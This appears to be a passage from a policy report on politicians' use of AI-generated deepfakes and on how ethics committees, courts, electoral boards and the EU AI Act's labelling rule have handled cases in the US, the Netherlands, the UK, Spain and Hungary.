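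No complaint to the Ethics Committee about the video is publicly known. The committee did not need one, because its rules let it look into any information it already has. It was also already investigating Collins. In September 2025, before the deepfake existed, the Office of Congressional Conduct (2026) had voted to refer him over possible misuse of congressional resources. The House Ethics Committee says it received the referral on 7 October and extended its review on 21 November, about ten days after the video came out.

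The committee closed the matter a year later. Mitchell (2026), in *Congressional ethics probe finds Mike Collins improperly paid intern*, reported that Collins would repay $2,880 because his office had overpaid an intern who was in a relationship with his chief of staff, Brandon Phillips. According to Frank (2026), in *Mike Collins called Ossoff ethics attack a ‘nothingburger.’ Now he’ll pay*, the committee found that Collins had not supervised Phillips sufficiently, but did not find that he had been directly involved in hiring the intern. It also examined flights and a hotel bill. Frank's account of the findings does not mention the deepfake.

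Even if the committee had taken up the video, the timing would have been poor, because the result came more than 13 months after the referral and three weeks after Collins lost to Ossoff. The committee can investigate only people who still belong to the House. It temporarily dropped Phillips from the inquiry after Collins fired him in May (Mitchell 2026, *Former aide to Mike Collins dropped from House Ethics probe*), and Collins's own term ends in January 2027. A member who gives up his House seat to run for the Senate will therefore be out of the committee's reach within two months of the election, whether he wins or loses. The same code binds Representative Derrick Van Orden, who responded with a cartoon duck to a rival's cease-and-desist letter about an AI video.

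### What the House has punished

The House can also discipline a member without waiting for its committee, as it did in 2021 after Gosar posted a manipulated video. The video was a clip from a Japanese animated series, edited so that a character with his face killed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative, and attacked President Biden. Gosar said it symbolized a fight over immigration policy and took it down after two days. Ten days after the post, the House censured him by 223 votes to 207 and removed him from his two committees.

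Nobody could have mistaken the cartoon for a record of a real event, so it was not a deepfake and probably fell outside the 2020 memo. Gosar's fake photograph of Obama was much closer to what the memo forbids, but he had received no sanction for it. The censure resolution focused on the danger that depictions of violence encourage real violence. It is a precedent for punishing a threatening video, but it is of little use to Ossoff, because Collins made him look callous and did not threaten him.

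The vote also followed party lines, with only two Republicans joining the Democratic majority in voting for the censure. In 2023 a Republican majority censured Adam Schiff, a Democrat, for having "misled the American public" with his claims about Donald Trump and Russia, so the House is willing in principle to treat misleading the public as misconduct. But both decisions depended on who controlled the chamber, and Collins's own party controlled it when his video appeared.

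The 2026 censure of Chuck Edwards, a North Carolina Republican, shows the committee working as intended. Axios' *House censures Chuck Edwards over "sexual harassment" of staff* reported that he had pursued two staff members in their twenties with gifts including jewellery, designer handbags and guns, and had read one of them a tearful poem at her leaving party. The committee found persistent, inappropriate conduct and recommended censure for the first time since 2010. The House censured him on 1 September by 413 votes to 2. Scalise told Axios that the committee had taken the matter seriously, "as they should".

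The committee found that Edwards had failed to follow the *spirit* of the rules on harassment. He denied any sexual or romantic intention, but the committee relied on how a reasonable person would interpret his behaviour. It could judge a deepfake in the same way, by what a reasonable viewer would take from the video, without establishing what the member intended. The vagueness of "reflects creditably" therefore does not explain why the memo has gone unused. A more likely explanation is that punishing a campaign deepfake would mean taking sides in an election, whereas the Edwards case had identifiable victims inside the institution, written evidence and no advantage for either party.

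### Does the Constitution protect members' posts?

The Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution gives members of Congress an immunity that might seem to cover their videos. They "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for any speech or debate in either House, so a member who defames somebody on the House floor cannot be sued for it.

In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to extend that protection to what members tell the public. Senator William Proxmire gave a monthly award for wasteful government spending, and one went to the agencies that had funded Ronald Hutchinson's research on aggression in monkeys. Hutchinson sued for defamation. The Court held that Proxmire would have been immune for a speech in the Senate, but not for his newsletters and press releases, because they were not part of the Senate's deliberations. Proxmire argued that informing the public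 is part of a senator's job. The justices agreed that this was valuable but did not think the clause covered it.

Under the Speech or Debate Clause, a post on X is much closer to a newsletter than to a speech in the chamber, and a campaign advertisement is even further from legislative work. If Collins had played his video during a House debate, no court could have held him liable for it. The clause does not restrict the Ethics Committee, because it bars questioning only in "any other Place", so the House can always question its own members.

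Members have a more useful protection against lawsuits in the Westfall Act, which also shields White House staff from libel claims over their work. In *Does v. Haaland* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims by students from a Kentucky school against Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Deb Haaland over social media posts, because commenting on public affairs was part of the lawmakers' jobs. A member might therefore be safer from a libel suit if he posts a deepfake from his official account than if his campaign posts it, even though the official account lends it more authority.

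### The Freedom Party's anonymous page

In the Dutch case, two members of parliament for the anti-immigration Freedom Party (PVV) at first hid that they were running a Facebook page supporting the party and its leader, Geert Wilders. The page was called "Wij doen GEEN aangifte tegen Geert Wilders" ("We are NOT filing charges against Geert Wilders"). The newspaper de Volkskrant identified the two as Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns on 27 October 2025, two days before a national election. According to Dutch News' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025), they had managed the page since 2014, and by then it had half a million unique visitors a day.

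Many of the page's AI images attacked Frans Timmermans, who led the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. One, from July, showed two police officers leading him away in handcuffs. It drew more than 800 likes and at least ten death threats, including "Hang him". DutchReview's *Two right-wing PVV MPs caught creating fake AI images of opposition leader* describes another in which he took cash from a white man and gave it to a Muslim couple. Trump and Newsom also posted AI videos of opponents in handcuffs, but under their own names.

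The weekly De Groene Amsterdammer linked Boon to at least six anonymous Facebook pages in December 2024, according to an online biography, *Maikel Boon*. That month another member, Mariëtte Patijn, asked him about such a page during a debate on employment agencies. He denied any involvement and said he did not support the page and would never contribute to it, according to the report of the parliament's integrity board, the College van onderzoek integriteit (2026). De Groene named him again as one of the page's managers on 16 October 2025, and de Volkskrant's article followed eleven days later.

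The page disappeared shortly after de Volkskrant approached the two men, who did not answer its questions. Wilders, who had used material from the page on his own X account, at first declined to comment. He then apologised to Timmermans, calling what had happened "inappropriate and scandalous", but announced no action against either man. Paul Bovend'Eert, an emeritus professor of constitutional law, found it incomprehensible that Wilders had not expelled them, given that Wilders himself has lived under guard for two decades because of death threats.

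GroenLinks-PvdA went to the police. Bart Schermer, a law professor, argued in Leiden University's *Spreading fake AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans is slander* (2025) that freedom of speech ends where somebody threatens or incites violence, and Dutch News reported his view that Boon and Crijns could face up to two years in prison. Prosecutors would have to show that the images conveyed a false accusation and that the pair had published them. Neither appears to have been charged. Timmermans resigned as leader on election night after his party lost seats, but there is no evidence that the images affected the result.

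### The inquiry into Boon

Sixteen people complained to the integrity board in October and November 2025. The board set aside the complaint against Crijns because he had left parliament, much as the US House committee loses its power over members who leave. It then had to decide whether the conduct code covered Boon's behaviour. The code does not mention synthetic media, so the board relied on an explanatory note to its first article, under which members must refrain from conduct that seriously harms the authority or dignity of the Dutch House.

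The board read this narrowly. Members have wide freedom to express themselves, and the harm must be to the House as an institution, not just to one member. The board was persuaded to investigate by the combination of threats against a colleague, the denials, the two men's refusal to answer questions and the condemnation from other members, including Boon's own leader.

The case had begun with death threats, but the inquiry then became a dispute about procedure. Boon objected that the board had removed the complainants' names from the copies it gave him, because he wanted to check that they existed. Asked how, he said he could search for them online, email them, or drive to their homes and ring the bell. The board called this inappropriate. He met the board twice. In April 2026 he told it that he saw no basis for further cooperation, and he never responded to the substance of the complaints.

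The board could do little about this because it has no investigative powers and depends on public sources and what the member chooses to tell it. Its main evidence was therefore the two publications' journalism. It finished its report on 31 July 2026, nine months after the election. Drimble's *PVV´er Boon wilde collega-Kamerleden thuis opzoeken na klachten AI-beelden* (2026) summarises a 22 September report by the regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant that the inquiry had stalled because Boon would not talk, although members are supposed to cooperate. He was still a PVV member of parliament at the time.

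Under the Dutch code, the board can recommend a reprimand or a suspension of up to a month, and the House then votes. In 2022 the House suspended Thierry Baudet, the leader of another right-wing party, for a week because he had not declared his outside income. As in Washington, the rule that members have enforced concerns money, so they could rely on documents and did not have to decide what political speech is acceptable.

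### What exposure added

In the Dutch case, exposure produced most of the results within a day. The page came down, the party leader apologised, and a police complaint was filed before the vote. Journalists can achieve very little of this when a campaign publishes deepfakes openly. When the NRSC or Collins's campaign posts a deepfake and announces it, there is nothing to uncover, and a reporter who asks for comment gets a prepared statement about new technology.

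Concealment also made the images more damaging to Boon. He had denied his part in the page in front of the whole House, so the images became evidence that he had lied to it, and the integrity board counted the denials among its reasons for investigating. If he had posted the same pictures under his own name as satire, his critics could still have cited the death threats, but they would have had a weaker argument that he had harmed the institution. The board, however, would not have needed his cooperation to establish who was responsible. A politician who publishes openly is therefore easier to investigate under the Dutch code but probably harder to find in breach of it.

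The PVV did pay damages for one AI image that it published openly, according to a Guardian report quoted in *Dutch far-right party pays damages to court artist* (Currier, 2026). In 2025 the court artist Petra Urban drew two Syrian brothers who had been jailed for murdering their sister. A PVV member of parliament used AI to make the men look more menacing, and the party's North Brabant branch put the result in a video on Instagram and Facebook. Urban could object because the drawing was hers and nobody had asked her permission. Copyright law gave her a quicker remedy than the conduct code gave a party leader for a fake arrest, and nobody had to decide whether the image was misleading.

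### The House of Commons and the Senedd

The code for British MPs is similar to the Dutch one in the relevant part. The version the House of Commons adopted in December 2022 forbids any action that would cause "significant damage to the reputation and integrity" of the House as a whole or of its members generally. The code lists honesty among its opening principles, but the commissioner who investigates complaints enforces the specific rules and does not look into members' views and opinions. A deepfake of one opponent would rarely damage the whole House, and an AI label would make a breach even harder to prove.

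The nearest thing to a test of the code was a fairly trivial case. In August 2023 Karl Turner, a Labour MP, posted a doctored picture of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, behind a bar with a badly poured pint. Critics treated it as a warning about AI in the coming election, but no finding against Turner under the code is known. Misleading the House is a separate and much more serious matter. In 2023 the Committee of Privileges found that Boris Johnson had deliberately misled MPs about parties held during the pandemic, and it would have recommended a 90-day suspension if he had not already resigned his seat. The rule against misleading the House applies to what a member tells it, so it would cover a false denial like Boon's but not the image itself.

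If a deepfake did come within the Commons code, the MP could lose their seat. A suspension of ten sitting days or more opens a recall petition, and if a tenth of the constituency's voters sign it, the seat becomes vacant and a by-election is held. Neither the US House nor the Dutch parliament has a penalty that lets voters decide whether to remove a member.

Wales has come closest to a rule against political lying itself. The code of its parliament, the Senedd, already requires members to act truthfully. In July 2024 the Welsh government promised a law to disqualify any member or candidate whom an independent judicial process had found guilty of deliberate deception. The Senedd's standards committee was wary of making lying by members a crime and preferred to strengthen the existing code. The bill that ministers introduced in November 2025 was narrower. It provided for recalling members,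 adding people from outside politics to the standards committee, and banning false or misleading statements of fact made before or during an election to affect a candidate's chances. The bill left the details of the ban to later regulations, so the ban did not apply at the Senedd election of 7 May 2026.

The Welsh ban would go beyond existing British election law, which since the nineteenth century has forbidden false statements only about a candidate's *personal* character or conduct. Under that law, an election court removed the Labour MP Phil Woolas from his seat in 2010 for falsely claiming that his opponent had courted the support of violent extremists. But a deepfake of a candidate announcing an unpopular policy usually misrepresents her politics, not her character, and the Welsh wording could cover that too.

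Whether the Welsh ban would cover a labelled deepfake depends on what counts as a statement of fact. A party could argue that a video marked "AI GENERATED" is not a claim that the candidate spoke the words, and with a large, permanent label it would probably win. A faint label like the one on the Talarico video is a harder case, because a court could ask what an ordinary viewer would have understood. Prosecutors would have an advantage over the Dutch integrity board, since a party that posts a video from its own account has admitted that the video is its own. But a criminal court would be unlikely to reach a verdict before polling day.

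## The Spanish People's Party video of invented confessions, 2026

On 21 October 2026 the People's Party (PP), the conservative party that led the opposition in Spain, posted an AI-generated video on social media. In it, six people linked to the governing Socialist party (PSOE) appear to admit to wrongdoing in words they never spoke. The general election was 39 days away, and the EU's AI Act had required deepfakes to be labelled for the past eleven weeks. The video had an AI label, but few viewers are likely to have read it. Complaints went to the electoral board, a civil court and a criminal judge, but none of them made the party take the video down before the vote.

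### The confessions

The PP was replying to a video in which Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister, said he was proud to be a *zurdo*. The word means left-handed, but right-wing politicians such as Argentina's president, Javier Milei, use it as an insult for people on the left. According to *Então sim, sou esquerdalha* (Salvador, 2026), Milei had criticised Sánchez in Madrid that week, and Sánchez was trying to reclaim the word. In the PP's version, the figures list their alleged offences and conclude that they must be *zurdos* too. The refrain in the headline of El Español's *Si cobrar mordidas es de zurdos, soy zurdo* (2026) translates roughly as "If taking kickbacks is for lefties, I'm a lefty".

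Begoña Gómez, Sánchez's wife, appears to say she got a university post thanks to her husband's job, and José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, a former Socialist prime minister, appears to talk about hiding jewellery in a safe. Other recreated figures admit to taking kickbacks or paying for sex. The PP also recreated the faces and voices of José Luis Ábalos, a former transport minister, Santos Cerdán, a former senior party official, and Leire Díez, a former party member accused of working to undermine judges and police for the Socialists' benefit. Gómez and Zapatero were under investigation over the matters the video mentions, and both denied wrongdoing.

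Bot Mutiny's *Spain's People's Party Posts AI Deepfake Ad of Socialist-Linked Figures* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, describes the AI label as tiny, nearly transparent type at the bottom of the picture. Within two days the video had almost 2 million views.

The PP's video turned allegations that its opponents denied into confessions. The party invented more than the Republican Senate committee, which built its video of James Talarico around his real posts.

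The party had published a similar video in March 2025. Dawn reported that "Corruption Island", a parody of the reality show *Temptation Island*, showed a bare-chested Sánchez with Gómez, Ábalos and others in swimwear. The PP removed the video from X after the Dominican Republic, where the programme is filmed, complained about the use of its map and flag. Ara's *Political communication* reports that the party was satisfied anyway, because the row had brought the video more attention. In 2026, none of the complainants got the party's video removed before the election.

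### Satire or accusation

The PP never hid that it had made the video or that it had used AI. Borja Sémper, its national spokesman, said there would have been a problem if the party had intended people to believe that the figures in the video were real, but that "everyone can see" it was exposing Socialist hypocrisy. He also praised the video's originality, according to *El PP defiende su vídeo 'deepfake' contra el PSOE* (Barrionuevo, 2026). Ester Muñoz, who coordinated the party's campaign, said the Socialists were used to doing as they liked on social media and were now surprised to see the PP using the same weapons.

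Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, called the video "a colossal lie" and said it was intolerable for a party to post it on its official accounts. He thought people who weren't used to AI could very easily mistake it for real footage.

Most of the nine legal experts El País asked concluded that the video was not illegal, because it carried a label and its overall tone was satirical. Íñigo Navarro, a former dean of law at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, thought the context made it obvious to everyone that the people shown had not said those things. Juan Antonio Lascuraín, a professor of criminal law, said that whether the video was ethical was a separate question from whether it was legal. José Javier Olivas, who studies populism and AI, said that putting words in other people's mouths was disinformation and crossed a red line.

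The PP has a stronger claim to parody than the Independence Institute, whose video of Cathy Kipp as a supermarket cashier did not imitate anything she had done. The PP was mocking a video that Sánchez had just published, and its suspects confess one after another with the same punchline, which real suspects would not do. But a viewer who had not seen Sánchez's video would miss much of the joke, and the PP's video imitated the faces and voices of real people.

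An AI label can tell viewers that the footage is fake, but it does not address the accusations in the video. The joke depends on those accusations being true, so someone who knows that Gómez never spoke the line about her job may still come away believing that she got it through her husband.

Spanish law would have strongly protected a PP politician who made the same allegation in a speech. Article 20 of the Spanish constitution protects opinions whether or not they are true, but protects reports of fact only when they are "truthful information". The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Spain, also accepts exaggeration and distortion as normal features of satire. The PP therefore gained much stronger legal protection by presenting the video as satire about corruption and not as information about what Gómez had said.

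### The electoral board

The Socialists complained to the Central Electoral Board, which oversees Spanish elections. The board is hard to accuse of favoring one side because eight of its members are Supreme Court judges chosen by lot, and the other five are professors whom the parties in parliament propose jointly.

The board rejected the complaint on 19 November, ten days before the vote. Aduriz (2026), in *La Junta Electoral abre expediente a Tellado*, reported that the board found no breach of the transparency legally required of parties, and so saw no reason to grant the Socialists' request to send the recording to prosecutors. El Español's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra el PP* (2026) also describes the complaint as dismissed. El Plural's *La JEC abre expediente a Tellado* (2026) says in its summary that the board ruled the complaint inadmissible, which would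 normally mean that the board had not considered the substance. The finding on transparency makes a dismissal on the merits more likely.

A finding that the PP was transparent makes more sense if it refers to who published the video. The party posted it on its official accounts, so voters knew who was attacking the Socialists. US federal election law treats the Republican Senate committee's signed videos in much the same way. Spain's general electoral law of 1985 contains no rule on deepfakes that would have forced the board to decide separately whether voters could see that the footage was artificial.

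The nearest provision in that law is article 148, which requires courts to impose prison sentences in the upper part of the range for slander and insult committed during the election campaign and in connection with it. The official campaign lasts only 15 days, and in 2026 it began on 13 November, more than three weeks after the PP posted its video. The video stayed relevant during the campaign, but a prosecutor would have had to argue that leaving it online was enough for article 148 to apply.

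A referral to prosecutors would also have been of limited use, because in Spain they cannot normally bring a case for defaming a private individual unless that individual makes a formal criminal complaint. The Socialists could ask the board to involve prosecutors, but the people in the video would have had to file the complaints themselves.

At the same session, the board opened proceedings on one complaint, against Miguel Tellado, the PP's secretary-general, for asking for votes before the campaign had begun. It turned down three complaints by Vox, the far-right party, against RTVE, the public broadcaster.

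That makes sense because the electoral law is meant to give parties equal conditions. It limits when they may campaign, what they may spend, how public broadcasters divide airtime and when newspapers may publish polls. A board can enforce most of these rules by checking dates, invoices and airtime, without deciding whether a politician is telling the truth. For example, asking for votes is illegal on the day before the campaign starts but legal the next morning.

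The penalties are modest even when a rule applies. The law sets fines for most infringements at €300 to €3,000 for officials and €100 to €1,000 for private individuals. Tellado faced a possible sanction for asking people to vote for his party, though the opening of proceedings against him did not establish that he had broken the rule. The party faced no sanction for inventing its opponents' confessions.

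Some outlets then reported that the board had approved the video, when it had only rejected a complaint. Crónica Central's *Un juzgado cita al PP a conciliación por un vídeo de IA* (2026), which compares how different outlets report a story, states that the board had endorsed the video's distribution and lists an OK Diario headline to the same effect. A party that publishes a deepfake openly can therefore benefit from a failed complaint by presenting the decision as proof that the video is acceptable.

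### Leire Díez's claim

Díez was the first of the people depicted to go to court. On 23 October, two days after the video appeared, she asked for its immediate removal and reportedly accused the PP of defamation and of stealing her digital identity. By 17 November, Madrid's Civil Court No. 8 had summoned the party to a conciliation hearing with her.

Spanish law requires an attempt at conciliation before a private individual can prosecute somebody for slander or insult. At the hearing, the parties try to reach a settlement, and the court does not decide who is right. The summons was therefore an early procedural step and not a sign that Díez's case was strong. She had asked for an urgent remedy, but nearly four weeks later she had only a date for the hearing. No outcome had been reported by early December.

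A civil claim would probably rely on a 1982 law that protects honour, privacy and a person's own image. It fits a deepfake better than anything in the electoral law does. It covers accusations that damage a person's dignity, and the use of their name, voice or image for advertising or similar purposes. If the claimant proves an unlawful intrusion, the law presumes that it caused harm. The court can order the publisher to stop, pay damages and publish the judgment.

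But under the 1982 law, people who hold public office, or whose profession makes them well known, cannot object to caricatures that accord with "social usage". This exception easily covers Zapatero and probably covers Ábalos and Cerdán. It is less clear whether it covers Díez, who held no office and became known to the public because of the allegations against her. Gómez has never held public office either, but she is the prime minister's wife and appears at his campaign events, so she will struggle to present herself as a private person.

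It is also unclear whether a lifelike imitation counts as a caricature. A caricaturist exaggerates someone's features so that nobody could mistake the drawing for a photograph, whereas the PP reproduced the features faithfully and exaggerated only the words. A judge could still treat the video as satire made with a new technique. Under a draft update to the law that the cabinet had already approved in January 2026, using AI to imitate someone's image or voice without consent could count as an intrusion, but satire about public figures would be allowed if it was clearly labelled as AI. A court applying that rule would have to decide whether the near-invisible notice was clear enough.

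### Begoña Gómez's complaint

On 28 October Sánchez confirmed in an interview that Gómez had filed a criminal complaint over the use of her image, according to Cruz Martín's *Sánchez confirma que Begoña Gómez ha denunciado al PP* (2026) for RTVE. El Español's *Begoña Gómez denuncia al PP por suplantar su imagen* (2026) reports that Sánchez criticised the PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, for endorsing the video and accused the party of using "the techniques of harassers". The PP responded by asking whether the Socialists had also filed a complaint against Díez.

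Sánchez probably meant harassment in the legal sense. Since 2022, article 172 ter of the Spanish criminal code has made it a crime to use a person's image without consent to place advertisements or open fake profiles, if this subjects the person to harassment or humiliation. The penalty is three months to a year in prison, or a fine. A typical offender would be a man who opens a dating profile in his former partner's name, so that strangers contact her. A campaign video could perhaps count as an advertisement, but Gómez would still have had to show that it subjected her to harassment or humiliation.

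The judge, María de Torres, refused the complaint on 3 December. She found neither harassment nor humiliation, and no offence in the videos (Público, *Una jueza rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez al PP*, 2026). One of her reasons was that Gómez had taken part in the Socialist campaign herself. *El juzgado rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP* (Pozas, 2026) reports that the judge thought this ruled out harassment, because nothing in Gómez's life had changed. Gómez had continued to campaign after the video came out (Rodríguez Corchado, *Revés judicial a Begoña Gómez*, 2026).

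This is a reasonable reading of a harassment offence. The law covers people who can no longer live normally because of what somebody has done with their image, and Gómez was still appearing at rallies. But it would be a bad general test for political deepfakes, because a victim would lose her case by carrying on in public and have a stronger claim if she withdrew from the campaign. Gómez's decision to keep campaigning also does not show whether viewers believed that she had admitted to getting her job through her husband.

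The judge's other reason would apply to many more videos. Barrionuevo (2026), in *El juzgado inadmite la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP*, reported that the judge considered the video political criticism protected by freedom of expression, even though it attributed to Gómez a false sentence about her university post. If other judges agree, a party will be able to attribute invented words to a politician's spouse as long as the words express a criticism that the party could lawfully make in its own name. The decision is one judge's refusal to open a criminal case, not a general approval of political deepfakes by Spanish courts. Gómez could normally appeal it, and it does not stop her from bringing a civil claim under the 1982 law.

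The decision came 43 days after the video and four days after the election of 29 November. By then Sánchez was acting prime minister, Feijóo had begun talks with Vox about forming a government, and the Socialists were arranging a caretaker leadership to manage Sánchez's succession. Most polls already pointed to a PP victory with Vox's support two days after the video was published, so the result does not show that the video changed any votes.

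### The AI Act's duty to label deepfakes

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in Spain without a Spanish law to implement it. Article 50(4), its transparency rule for deepfakes, took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing other parts of the act in November 2025 but did not propose changing that date.

The duty falls on the *deployer*, which is any person or body, public or private, that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A party that makes a campaign video with AI is clearly a deployer. If it hires an agency, the agency is using the system too, and the party could argue that only the agency has the duty. A politician who only reposts a stranger's clip, as Ronald dela Rosa did in the Philippines, probably has no duty, because he has not used an AI system to make the clip.

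The EU's AI Act requires a deployer who creates a deepfake to disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. The act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, places or events and would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Article 50(5) requires the notice to be "clear and distinguishable" and to reach viewers by the time they first see the material.

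The AI Act imposes a lighter duty on deployers of deepfakes that are part of an "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional work. They must still disclose that the work contains AI-generated material, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. This exemption is narrower than Colorado's satire exemption, which excused the inadequate label on the Kipp video.

The act applies whether or not an election is near, and it does not depend on intent to deceive. It protects everyone, including people such as Gómez who are not candidates. But it does less than the complainants wanted, because it does not forbid a deepfake that the deployer labels. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, state that a correct label does not make the content lawful under other rules. Whether the video was properly labelled would therefore not have settled Díez's defamation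 claim.

The Commission has been working on guidelines and a voluntary code of practice to supplement the article. The first draft of the code, published in December 2025, proposed a common European icon for labelled content, with an abbreviation such as "AI" to be used until the icon was ready. A party that used the icon would find it much easier to show that it had complied than one that designed its own notice.

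### Would the PP's label have been enough?

The party's best argument would be that the video was not legally a deepfake. If everyone could see that the confessions were a joke, as Sémper said, they would not "falsely appear" authentic, and no duty would arise. But the act imposes its lighter duty on deepfakes in *evidently* satirical works, and that provision would apply to almost nothing if obvious satire could never contain a deepfake. The more natural reading is that a realistic imitation of Gómez's face and voice remains a deepfake even when the context makes the joke clear.

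The PP would then have to rely on the lighter duty. The video probably qualifies, given the refrain and the parody of Sánchez, though López's worry about viewers unfamiliar with AI makes the "evidently" requirement harder to meet. The label would still have had to be clear and distinguishable, and tiny, almost transparent type seems unlikely to meet that standard, especially on a phone. The permission to avoid spoiling a work allows a small notice in a corner, but not obviously one that viewers are unlikely to notice, and solid letters of the same size would not have spoiled the joke.

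The label would most likely have failed even the more generous standard. In its favour, reporters found it, and most of El País's experts took it into account when they concluded that the video was legal. But those experts were answering the broader question of whether the video was lawful satire. A notice of any sort helps the PP on that question, whereas article 50 concerns whether ordinary viewers could read it. No regulator or court has publicly applied the article to this video, and the electoral board's finding on party transparency does not settle whether the label complied.

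### Nobody to enforce it

Anyone who thinks a deployer has broken the act may complain to a national supervisory authority. In Spain that is mainly the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA). No complaint to AESIA about the PP video is publicly known, nor is any investigation opened on the agency's own initiative.

The possible fines are far larger than any other penalty the party risked. The act allows fines of up to €15 million for breaches of article 50, or up to 3% of worldwide turnover for a business if that is higher. Member states have to write the detailed penalty rules, and the Spanish government's draft law of March 2025 classed failure to label a deepfake properly as a serious infringement, with fines starting at €500,000. That minimum would be more than 150 times the €3,000 that the electoral board can impose for most infringements.

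The size of the fine matters less if it comes long after the vote. Article 50 has no fast procedure for elections. An agency would have had to establish who used the AI system, hear the party's defence and decide whether the notice was clear, and the PP would presumably have appealed. The process could not realistically have finished in 39 days, so nobody could have expected a fine before 29 November. An early public warning to the party might have been possible, and would have been more useful.

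AESIA's independence is also a problem. The AI Act requires supervisory authorities to act impartially, but AESIA is attached to the ministry for digital transformation. Óscar López, who headed the ministry during the campaign, had already condemned the video on television. If AESIA had threatened the PP, the main opposition party, with a fine of at least half a million euros weeks before an election, the party could have made the threat a strong campaign issue, with some justification.

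The 2025 draft tried to deal with this by giving the electoral board responsibility for AI systems that affect democratic processes, leaving most other systems to AESIA. It is unclear whether this division would have covered a labelling failure in a campaign video. If it had, the case would have gone to the electoral board, whose judges and professors saw no lack of transparency in the video on 19 November.

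## Viktor Orbán's AI videos in the 2026 Hungarian election, and platform rules

Hungary voted on 12 April 2026, almost four months before the EU's duty to label deepfakes took effect. By then Prime Minister Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, had been publishing AI-generated attacks on the opposition for most of a year, many of them under their own names. Hungarian law did little to stop them. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from the election observers of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, found that the law did not regulate online campaigning sufficiently and left it unclear which institution was responsible. The media authority expected people to complain to the platforms before complaining to it. In practice, the main check on the ruling party's videos was therefore the platforms' own rules, including Facebook's.

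### A phone call from Brussels

Around early February 2026, Orbán posted an AI-generated video on Facebook. It shows Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, calling Péter Magyar, the leader of the opposition party Tisza, on a red landline during a thunderstorm. She tells him in Hungarian to send money to Ukraine, and the fake Magyar answers that he must win the election first. According to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video*, Orbán wrote in the post that for now this was "only the work of artificial intelligence", but could become reality after a bad decision on 12 April.

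That was a much plainer disclosure than the faint corner label on the Republican Senate committee's video of James Talarico. It was also part of the attack, because viewers read that the call had never happened but soon might. No label could correct that prediction or answer the accusations in the Spanish People's Party video.

Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking outlet, generally did not check such videos because doing so would only have stated the obvious. The European fact-checkers' network to which Lakmusz belongs gave the von der Leyen call as an example of a clearly fictional scene (EFCSN, 2026). The Commission's president speaks Hungarian in the call, which few Hungarians are likely to have believed she can do.

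Magyar called Orbán a "petty fraudster" and announced legal proceedings. He urged supporters to report the post to Meta, for example as defamation or a breach of data protection, and suggested that Orbán record the "original version" with Vladimir Putin. No ruling on the video is publicly known. Shortly before the vote, Meta told Euronews that it had removed none of the prime minister's posts (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Pro-Orbán actors accuse Meta of interference in Hungarian elections*).

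### Dead soldiers and missing labels

The Budapest branch of Fidesz posted the campaign's most notorious video on 18 February. The 33-second video cuts between a little girl crying at a window and her father, a soldier in Hungarian uniform, who kneels blindfolded on a battlefield and is shot. In the caption, quoted in Reuters' *Hungary opposition condemns Fidesz election video with fictitious execution scene* (2026), the branch called the scene a nightmare that "Brussels is preparing to make" a reality. Tisza had said it would not send weapons or troops to Ukraine. Magyar called the video "soulless manipulation", and Orbán's chief of staff, Gergely Gulyás, replied that it showed "the reality of the war".

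Fidesz also disclosed the use of AI this time, though ambiguously. *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026), by WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video evidence, quotes the caption on the party's official account: "This video may be an AI video, but war is truly horrific!" Like the clip of the invented schoolboys in the Philippines, the video showed no real person, so it was not a deepfake.

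ODIHR reported that the National Election Commission received 62 complaints about social media content, including 14 about one AI-generated video that ODIHR did not name. It found that the authorities took no action on complaints about the online campaign. One person also complained to the EU about an AI video featuring a child, which they called "emotional terror".

Dead soldiers were already a familiar theme by then. *AI Content Proliferates In Hungary Ahead Of Next Year's Elections* (2025) describes a video on Orbán's own accounts in which soldiers leave for Ukraine and return in caskets. The Hungarian news site Telex had reported on other videos the previous summer. Its article *Fidesz and AI* (2025) describes one, posted by the leader of the Fidesz parliamentary group, in which a laughing Magyar cuts through the fence on the Serbian border.

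Some of the party's labels were poor, and some posts had none. Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025) describes a talk show on which Balázs Németh, the spokesman for Fidesz's parliamentary group, introduced an AI-generated clip of Magyar smashing a cardboard cutout of Orbán. Magyar had taken such a cutout on stage but had not smashed it. The group then posted an excerpt without the introduction, adding only that Magyar's nerves were "wearing thin". Viewers could not tell from the post that the attack was invented.

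Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director, who is not related to him, posted a realistic AI video of a Tisza activist sending people to the Fidesz stall instead. When Telex asked why it had no label, his office sent a screenshot of one. The label appeared only in Facebook's mobile app, so people using a browser didn't see it. A similar clip on Gulyás's page had the words "AI-generated video" in the picture itself, which is an easy way for politicians to make the label visible to all viewers.

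Krekó, Demény and colleagues (2026) report in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that 73% of 1,000 adults surveyed by telephone in late March said they had seen AI-generated political content on social media. More than a third said they had at some point taken manipulated content for real. The true share may be higher, because people who never discovered their mistake could not report it.

### Megafon, and the clip of Orbán from 2016

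Fidesz also benefited from Megafon, a network of influencers who publish pro-Fidesz messages. According to EFCSN, Megafon trained almost 70 Fidesz candidates in social media before the 2024 local elections, and two of its featured influencers stood for Fidesz in 2026. Megafon's revenue in 2025 was 5.8 billion forints, about $19 million, but the exact source of the money is unknown. In 2022 a court accepted that the press had reasonable grounds to conclude that public money might be involved.

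A network like this makes it harder to hold a party responsible for its videos. An influencer can publish under his own name while the party denies involvement, and the rules for parties and candidates do not clearly apply to him.

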